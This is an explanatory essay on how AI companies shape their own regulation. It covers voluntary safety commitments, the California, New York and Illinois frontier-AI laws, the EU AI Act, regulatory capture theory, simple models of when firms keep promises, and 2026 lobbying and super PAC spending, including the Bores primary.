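# Corporate influence on AI regulation and the difficulty of assessing self-regulation

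## AI companies, their promises and the rules they face

Corporate influence on AI regulation is the effect that companies building, supplying or funding artificial intelligence have on what governments discuss, propose and adopt. Self-regulation is the related practice of these companies writing rules for themselves. The two are hard to study separately. In the United States, companies made public promises about safety before any state had passed a law on the most capable models, and legislators later based these laws partly on the promises. As of December 2026, the promises and the laws coexist.

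### Who takes part

Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, matter most here. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few others. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell them processors. Investors fund the developers and also lose money when a rule delays a product. These roles overlap. Google, for example, trains models, designs its own chips and has invested in Anthropic.

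Trade associations lobby for many firms at once. Frontier developers also have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023 to share safety practices (Ee and O'Brien, 2023, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). By 2025, Amazon and Meta had joined, bringing the membership to six (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

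Civil society groups lobby as well as companies. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis of the state's main AI safety bill, lists three such groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Legislators and governors decide what becomes law, and agencies apply it. Some of those agencies are small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit of the European Union's AI Office had 36 staff when the office was about to gain its enforcement powers in the summer of 2026.

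### Influence, capture, self-regulation and promises

Industry influence means any effect that companies have on what policymakers discuss, propose or adopt, whether good or bad for the public. Suppose a draft bill covers models according to the computing power that went into their original training run. An engineer from one of the developers tells the committee that companies go on to spend more computing power on fine-tuning, and the committee rewrites the clause to count both. The company has changed the law by supplying a correct technical fact, and the law is better for it. (The engineer is invented, but California's law does count both.)

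Regulatory capture is a narrower kind of influence, in which a regulated industry turns policy away from the public interest and towards its own. For example, a developer might persuade committee members to set the computing threshold just above its own models, only to spare itself the cost of complying. An outsider would see a meeting followed by an amended clause, whether or not it was capture. To call it capture, the outsider has to know roughly what the clause would have been without the meeting and what the public interest required, and people disagree about both.

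Self-regulation means that companies set and enforce their own rules, alone or as a group. For example, a developer may forbid any release until its own safety team has approved it. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its conduct that no law requires it to make or keep, such as letting independent experts test a model before release. Either can exist without the other, since a company may have strict internal rules that it has never published, or publicly promise something that its internal rules don't cover.

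### What the companies have promised

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to announce eight promises. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies undertook:

1. to test their systems for security before release, partly through independent experts;
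2. to share information about managing AI risks with each other, governments, academics and civil society;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
4. to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
5. to develop watermarks or similar methods that show when content is AI-generated;
6. to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
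7. to prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Wang and colleagues show that the original July 2023 wording applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, which excluded every model then on the market. For the September signatories, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

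The commitments had other gaps. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had promised to test their models without saying how a bad result would affect the decision to release them. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), a same-day Associated Press report published by PBS, noted the lack of detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Only the sixth promise commits a company to publishing anything about its own conduct, so a company could keep the other seven without leaving any public evidence that it had. Nobody presented the list as a finished system. The White House said it would also pursue legislation, and the companies said they meant to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

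The next round of commitments was more specific. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included most of the White House's first signatories, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below limits set in advance.

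A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Under the Seoul text, the developer sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced, and assesses its models against them before release and, where appropriate, during training. It also describes the safeguards that would reduce the risk, such as changing the model's behaviour or guarding its weights more closely, and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold anyway. A framework might, for instance, prohibit the sale of a model that can give a novice real help in making a pathogen until the developer has shown that its safeguards block such help.

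The Seoul commitments are much easier to check than the 2023 list, and their signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But the developer makes nearly every judgement. Governments and other trusted parties may contribute to the thresholds, but the company sets them and decides whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may revise its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or would expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each of these allowances is reasonable on its own, since no developer should, for example, publish instructions for defeating its own safeguards. Together, though, they mean that outsiders who want to check a company's conduct must rely on what it chooses to disclose.

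Voluntary commitments have real advantages, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Companies can try different methods, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. But they face no penalty for breaking their promises, and they can take credit for signing even if they do only part of what they promised, or nothing. Wang and colleagues, who scored the sixteen White House signatories, mainly criticize the design of the commitments, because the White House collected public promises without creating a mechanism to monitor them. Governments still use voluntary commitments. The most recent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

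### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest rules. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission of their models and assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including help with biological or chemical weapons and loss of human control. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

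Since that date the Commission's AI Office can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But in guidance published before the powers took effect, the European Commission (2026) called technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserved the formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's delay to its rules for "high-risk" AI, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, does not directly affect these powers,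 as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the delay was still a proposal.

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires these developers to write and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. The law protects employees who report dangers.

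SB 53 then requires the developer to comply with its own framework. Breaking the framework, previously only a broken promise, is now a violation for which the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million. For the smallest company in this class, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue per violation. SB 53 does not tell a developer how high to set its thresholds, and a developer may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey defends laws of this type, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The drawback is that a cautious company that writes a demanding framework takes on more legal risk than a careless one that writes a weak framework.

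Developers must also tell the state about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The term is defined narrowly, so the theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will learn of them mainly through anonymized yearly summaries starting in 2027.

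New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, which moved the text closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same duty to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Where the two laws differ, New York's is mostly stricter. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and file a statement identifying their main owners, and it sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services may also add reporting requirements by regulation. That office opened registration for large developers on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's Attorney General announced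 a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law that also requires independent audits, which the other two states do not. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance and must publish the result with redactions (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

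Congress could still override California's SB 53. The Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind, and a draft federal bill of June 2026 would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). California's legislators allowed for this by writing SB 53 to give way wherever federal law preempts it.

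The findings at the start of SB 53 also show where the legislators got their main idea. In them, the legislators credited the major developers with having already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but complained that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. They then made the practice compulsory. They may have been learning from the people who knew most about the subject, or the companies, by promising first, may have settled the form of the rules that would later bind them. How much do companies shape the rules they live under? And how can outsiders know whether a company keeps its promises when it sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and writes the reports?

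## What theory predicts about industry influence and self-regulation

Social scientists debated industry influence and self-regulation long before there was an AI industry. Most of their cases come from railways, airlines and banks, but their theories make definite predictions about a field led by a few firms. The theories also explain why people so easily misread the evidence.

### Why a few firms can outweigh the public

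George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He rejected the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Scholars now treat the article as the founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used that phrase in it.

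Stigler's argument starts from a government's powers to tax, forbid and license, which no company has. An industry might use these powers to get a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. A subsidy is less useful than it looks, because newcomers would rush in to share it. Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

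Voters can tolerate a rule that costs them more than it benefits an industry because each voter loses so little. Suppose a rule is worth $300 million a year to three firms and costs 150 million people $4 a year each. The public loses $600 million, twice what the firms gain. But each firm has $100 million a year at stake and will pay for lawyers, lobbyists and studies, while hardly anyone will spend an evening reading a bill to save $4. In Stigler's account, elections don't correct the imbalance because people vote rarely and on all issues at once. A politician who turns down ten industries gives all ten a reason to back an opponent, and most of the voters who benefit never hear about it.

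Firms have a smaller version of the same problem. Each would rather let the others pay for lobbying, since a favourable rule also helps firms that contributed nothing. Stigler conjectured that an industry with fewer, larger firms would raise more money for lobbying.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. States set looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, and also where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, on which trucks barely competed with them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. States with better roads also tended to allow heavier trucks, which fits the view that legislators were protecting the roads in the public interest.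 A second test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave results that Stigler admitted were not robust.

Frontier developers are few and rich, so this theory predicts that they will organise easily. It doesn't predict that they will always win, because anyone else with a large stake can organise too. Stigler found that states with a lot of livestock were slower to license vets, whose customers were farmers with an interest in cheap vets. AI developers face organised opponents of this kind, such as copyright holders. The theory is less able to explain why three advocacy groups backed California's SB 53, since they were campaigning for a benefit spread across the public.

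### Influence without a bargain

Stigler's politicians trade favours for votes and money. Later scholars described kinds of influence that need no trade at all.

A regulator may depend on the firm for facts. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on "information capture", in which an industry can overwhelm US agencies with complex material because they must consider everything outsiders submit. An agency acting in good faith may also lack the means to read a company's data sceptically. The 36-person evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office is an obvious candidate for this kind of dependence.

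A regulator's dependence on industry for information doesn't prove that industry has captured it. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter discuss the political scientist Nolan McCarty's analysis of regulators who want only to serve the public. These regulators may still seem to favour industry when they decide complex matters, because they need its knowledge. Even so, the public may be better off with such a regulator than with a ban or no regulation.

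Cultural capture affects how officials see the problem. Kwak's examples come from banking. In 1992 a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank, claiming that its credit card late fees broke state law. During the case, the federal bank regulator proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. That left Citibank bound only by the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. An honest official could have defended the rule, since freeing banks from fifty states' fee limits might make credit cheaper. Supporters of federal preemption make much the same argument about state AI laws. Kwak asks why officials kept choosing the view of the public interest that suited the banks when several were plausible.

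Part of Kwak's answer, as ProMarket summarised it, is that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know. This could easily happen in AI, where the officials who can evaluate a frontier model often have the same training as the people who build one. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that such influence is very hard to prove, because every regulatory decision has more than enough causes and there is little data on social ties, such as whose children go to school together.

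### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too readily. They set a deliberately high bar. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. state what the public interest required, precisely enough that somebody else could show the statement to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
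3. show that the industry intended this shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Critics often skip the last step and offer a motive instead. In a much-quoted letter from 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railway commission. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take the railways' view. The letter is evidence of what one lawyer expected, but it doesn't show whether the commission behaved that way.

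A rule that matches a firm's wishes also doesn't prove capture, since every rule benefits someone. The firm may have wanted what the public needed, or legislators may have favoured it by mistake. In 1927, for example, US radio regulators refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. This protected existing stations from competition, and for decades scholars cited it as a classic case of capture. But Moss and Carpenter report that a re-examination of the record found no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision, because it kept costs down and reception clear.

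SB 53 raises the same difficulty, since it required what the leading developers were already doing. This overlap is a reason to examine how the bill changed in the legislature, but it isn't evidence of capture by itself.

The first step of the test is especially hard to apply to AI. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggested taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works when an agency is applying a law, but much of the fight over AI is about whether to pass a law at all, which leaves no statute to measure against.

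Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard for proving capture will miss some real cases. Companies that influence policy in private conversation leave little record of their intentions, so a failure to prove capture is weak evidence that none took place. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, a rule does less good than it should, but the public is still better off with it. Only strong capture justifies scrapping or replacing the rule. Evidence that a developer weakened a safety law is therefore not enough to show that the state would be better off without it.

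### Two stories about AI companies

People who accuse AI companies of capture disagree about what the companies want.

In one account, the leading firms want strict rules because a large company can absorb compliance costs that a small one can't. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that powerful organisations could easily use AI safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler's reasoning to Big Tech, arguing that new technology laws tend to entrench the firms they target and that courts can handle most harms from AI with old general rules on negligence, contract and fraud. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, borrows the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Bans on selling alcohol benefited both Baptists, who wanted less drinking, and bootleggers, who wanted less competition. R Street casts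 AI safety advocates as the Baptists, who may be sincere and still supply the moral case for a rule from which someone else profits.

The opposite view is that companies want weak rules or none. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) and AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* take this view, as do most of the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed. Moss and Carpenter think that, across the economy, pressure to weaken regulation, which they call corrosive capture, is now probably more common than the pursuit of entry barriers. One reason may be that firms can easily agree to ask for less regulation because it saves all of them money, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

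Yew and Judge's main evidence is how companies describe evaluations, the tests of what a model can do. In their safety frameworks, companies present these tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous. But when legislators propose binding rules, the same companies stress that the science of evaluation is immature. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then help pay for research to develop the science, while the voluntary system continues.

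This describes well how the argument serves the companies, but it doesn't prove capture, because both of the companies' claims could be true. A test may be good enough to tell a developer when to be careful and still too crude to write into a statute. Amodei was also objecting to prescriptive legislation, which leaves room for other kinds. Yew and Judge describe what the safety measures can do for a company, without claiming that the measures are ineffective or insincere. Carpenter and Moss would also ask what the company intended and what it caused.

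Theory predicts that a leading developer will publicly welcome regulation whether it wants to shut out rivals or to be left alone, so such statements don't show which motive it has. The amendments it asks for are better evidence. If a bill covers models above a certain amount of training computation, a firm that wants to shut out rivals should ask for a lower threshold, or for an expensive licence that every developer must buy. A firm that wants to be left alone should ask for a higher threshold, for voluntary standards, or for a mild federal law that preempts stricter state ones. Smaller developers' reactions are also useful evidence, since they have good reason to oppose an entry barrier. SB 53 would be a poor entry barrier, because its strictest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, which mostly exempts the leaders' smaller rivals.

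A company may also have a respectable reason to ask for strict rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it to a particular use. In the model, suitable safety standards for both firms make the technology safer and improve its performance compared with no regulation, because the standards act as a commitment device that lets each firm count on the other to do its part. A developer that wants strict rules for this reason would be hard to distinguish from one that wants to keep out competitors, unless the legislature exempts small rivals and the developer still supports the bill.

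In the same model, a weak standard that binds only the specialist can make the technology less safe than no standard. So a developer that tells legislators to regulate the uses of AI but not the models themselves may be asking for a rule that makes the technology less safe, even if it believes its argument.

Weak rules can also arise without capture. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes policymakers who believe that safety oversight would make their country lose the AI race. The resulting policy would look the same whether they reached that belief on their own or companies deliberately taught it to them for profit. The first may be a serious mistake but isn't capture, while the second could be cultural capture.

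### Why companies volunteer promises

A company may make a promise to forestall a law, to reassure customers, or because it means it. A company, or even a single executive, can easily have more than one of these motives.

An industry can forestall a law by promising voluntary measures that leave its supporters too little to gain from campaigning for it. Suppose a law would give the public safety worth 100 and cost the industry 60, and that its supporters must spend 30 on a campaign that is sure to succeed. They will campaign, because the public gains 70 after the cost of the campaign. Now suppose the industry promises voluntary measures that are worth 75 to the public and cost the industry only 35. The law would add only 25 to the public's benefit, which is less than the campaign costs, so its supporters give up. The industry saves 25, and the public also gains because it gets 75 instead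 of 70.

That is a good argument for self-regulation only if the companies keep their word. If they deliver only 20 of the 75 and the law's supporters don't notice, the public ends up 50 worse off than with the law. Yew and Judge compare the tactic to backburning, in which firefighters start a controlled fire to stop a wildfire.

The history of AI regulation only partly fits this model. The White House commitments of 2023 did not stop California, New York or Illinois from legislating. The commitments may have delayed or softened these laws, but that is much harder to show.

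Promises that reassure customers can require little of the company making them. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's 2023 statement that its safety framework "will not alter current uses of Claude", its AI model, and suspect that such frameworks change little in practice. The statement may also be innocent, because a framework written for dangerous future models should not restrict harmless current ones.

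Voluntary schemes also risk adverse selection, meaning they may attract the firms that least deserve the credit. If anyone can sign a safety pledge and nobody checks compliance, a careless firm can improve its reputation without changing anything, while a careful firm gains little because its customers already trust it. Once customers notice who has signed, the pledge loses its value and careful firms stop signing. Researchers have looked for this pattern in the chemical industry's self-regulation. Since most of the leading AI developers signed the AI pledges, the problem matters less for who signs than for how much each developer did afterwards.

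A scheme that offers a bigger reward for joining has to be more selective about whom it admits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies should be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The developers most likely to face such lawsuits would gain the most from joining, so the plan depends on the private bodies being willing to turn them away. Ball recognises that competing bodies might lower their standards to win business, and includes safeguards against this.

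### When it pays to keep a promise

Suppose a firm has promised to let outside experts test each model before release. Keeping the promise costs it 10, and getting caught breaking it would cost 40 in lost customers, staff and goodwill. A purely self-interested firm keeps the promise only if the chance of getting caught is at least 25%, because below that the expected cost of breaking it is less than 10.

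At a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is only 2, so the firm saves 8 on average by breaking the promise. The penalty would have to rise from 40 to 200 before keeping the promise cost no more than breaking it. If the penalty only doubled to 80, the chance of detection would still have to be 12.5%.

Another firm values safety for its own sake and would count skipping the tests as a loss of 12 even if nobody found out. Since 12 is more than 10, it keeps its promise whatever the chance of detection.

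Outsiders can hardly tell these two firms apart, because both signed the same text and both say they are complying. At a 5% detection rate, a check on the self-interested firm finds nothing 19 times in 20, which is the same result outsiders see at the sincere firm. An observer who starts out thinking that a firm is equally likely to be either kind should raise the chance that it is sincere from 50% to about 51% after one check finds no breach, and to only about 63% after ten independent checks find none. If the detection rate rose to 25%, the self-interested firm would keep its promise too. Outsiders still couldn't tell which firm was which, but they would have much less need to, because both would be letting the experts in.

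Even a firm that was sincere when it signed may break its promise under competitive pressure. Suppose a rival is about to release a competing model, which raises the cost of delaying for testing from 10 to 30. At a 5% detection rate, the firm that values safety at 12 has a total incentive of 14 to keep its promise (12 from its own values and 2 from the risk of getting caught). That is less than the cost of the delay, so the firm will break its promise.

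In practice the firm also has some control over the 5%, because it decides much of what it publishes and who may examine its models. A self-interested firm will want to keep that number low, but a sincere one has a commercial reason to want it higher if inspectors can keep its secrets, because it is already paying the 10 and its rival isn't.

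## Lobbying and election spending records

If a few rich firms organise as easily as Stigler's theory predicts, their spending should show it. Companies in the United States and the European Union must report part of what they spend on influencing policy, so researchers can study those amounts, but it is much harder to tell what the companies got for the money.

### What companies have to report

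A company that lobbies the US federal government must file a quarterly report of its total lobbying spending, the subjects it lobbied on, and the chambers and agencies its lobbyists contacted. Anthropic reported nearly $2 million for the second quarter of 2026, on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The company doesn't have to divide the sum among the subjects, name the officials its lobbyists met, or disclose what they asked for, so the filing alone doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted stricter or looser safety standards.

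A lot of influence doesn't appear in these filings. A person who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying doesn't have to register as a lobbyist. A former official can therefore advise a company on strategy, and a chief executive can phone a senator now and then, without either being named. Companies also don't report grants to universities and think tanks as lobbying, even if the researchers later advise legislators.

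A company that wants to meet senior EU officials signs up for the EU's transparency register. Once a year, it reports a range for its estimated lobbying costs, the number of people who do the lobbying and the EU proposals they follow. The European Commission also publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, which American filings don't cover. Because the estimates are annual, most of what companies spent in Brussels in 2026, the year the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, will appear only in 2027. Companies can also leave out their lobbying of national governments, even though those governments vote on EU laws.

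American election records are more detailed. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) who its donors are and how much it spends for or against each candidate. Some nonprofits also spend on elections but don't have to name their donors, so campaigners call their spending "dark money".

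The largest AI network, Leading the Future, includes three super PACs and a nonprofit, Build American AI. The network's main super PAC had reported raising $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which links its figures to the filings. Two weeks later, the network announced that its groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference of about $65 million may have been pledges or gifts received after 31 March, and some may have gone to the nonprofit, in which case the public may never learn who gave it.

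Outgoing payments can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### What the companies spent on lobbying

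OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review of their filings that the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) published in October 2026. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

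Estimates of total spending also differ. Going by POGO's figures, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI together spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, a total of about $4.4 million. Double counting is a common error in such totals, because outside lobbying firms report what each client paid them and the client's own report already includes those payments. The difference here may have another cause, but both counts show steep growth.

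The totals also include lobbying on issues other than safety. In the first quarter, OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing, while Meta and Google lobbied on children's online safety and workforce training, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). A company can therefore double its lobbying budget because of a copyright dispute, without lobbying on frontier models.

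AI companies' opponents also pay lobbyists. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, some of it from the music business. The Recording Industry Association of America spent over $1 million that year, and the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did, Bloomberg Government found.

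POGO's total includes Anthropic, which has asked for more regulation than its rivals want, and election records show that AI companies' backers have spent millions against each other. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Who pays for the election committees

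The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that would preempt state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. The network supports Democrats through one committee, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission.

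Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. It too has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it is spent on elections. The condition does restrict that gift, but money for the nonprofit's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns. By June 2026 the nonprofit had also received $30 million from donors it had not named, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online compilation of filings and news reports.

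Meta set up its own committees. The same compilation lists one for state races in Texas and another in Illinois, which together had spent $1.9 million by June. It also lists two dormant committees, holding $45 million and $20 million, and groups Meta with Leading the Future on the industry's side. Because Meta has concentrated on state politics, counts of spending on Congress omit most of this money.

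The donors give public-spirited reasons. Leading the Future's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said that leadership in AI would determine economic growth, national security and America's place in the world economy, and that "demagoguery" could make the country fall behind. They told NOTUS that candidates who understood this could expect help spreading the message. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that the group says it supports regulation so long as Congress takes the lead. That could mean one coherent set of rules, or a mild federal law that preempts strict state laws.

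Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both camps as one industry. The Center, which campaigns for stricter election finance law, calculates that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. It argues that these donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, and oil and drug companies before it, and that their money makes it hard for anyone else to be heard. The Center wants fuller disclosure, better enforcement of the ban on coordinating with candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited election spending.

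The study is convincing about access. Hardly any voter can give $25 million, and this is a reasonable objection to the system even if the donors disagree with each other. The study is less convincing when it claims that AI companies' early gifts to President Trump, including money for his inauguration, produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. The administration has staked its economic programme on the AI industry, as Rouhandeh (2026) notes in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, so it might have done much of what the companies wanted without the gifts.

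### The Bores primary

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. More than a quarter of that money went to the 23 June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act.

The filings clearly show which side each group took in this race, but news reports give different sums, partly because they appeared at different times. By 4 June, Leading the Future's Democratic arm had spent $4.17 million against Bores, according to Transformer's tracker. Public First's Democratic arm had spent $3.01 million for Bores, and two other committees had added about $2.5 million. By the end of the race, Sataua reports, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First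 about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Some of the gap may come from You Can Push Back, a separate committee that also supported Bores. Its funder is Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic.

Bores lost, finishing second to Micah Lasher. This was the result Leading the Future wanted, although the AI money on Bores's side was nearly twice as large. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). So the industry's largest attack of the year ended with one advocate of regulation losing to another, who went on to the general election.

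Leading the Future spent nearly all of its money for opposing candidates on this one race. Of the $24.7 million it had spent on candidates by July, it used about $8 million to oppose Democrats and none to oppose Republicans, according to Citation Needed, White's newsletter. It spent the rest supporting candidates of both parties.

### How to read a win rate

Super PACs often advertise how often their candidates win. After the November elections, a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's network and the model for Leading the Future, claimed winners in 86 of 93 races (92%). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

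In total, Fairshake's candidates won 84 of 92 races, or 91%, close to what the spokesman claimed. But in the 18 races where money could plausibly change the result, they won 10, or 56%. A fair coin tossed 18 times will come up heads at least 10 times in about 41% of attempts, so this record is little evidence that Fairshake's money had any effect. A network can also raise its overall rate by adding safe seats. If Fairshake had written small cheques to another 100 certain winners, its rate would have risen to 96% without any change in Congress.

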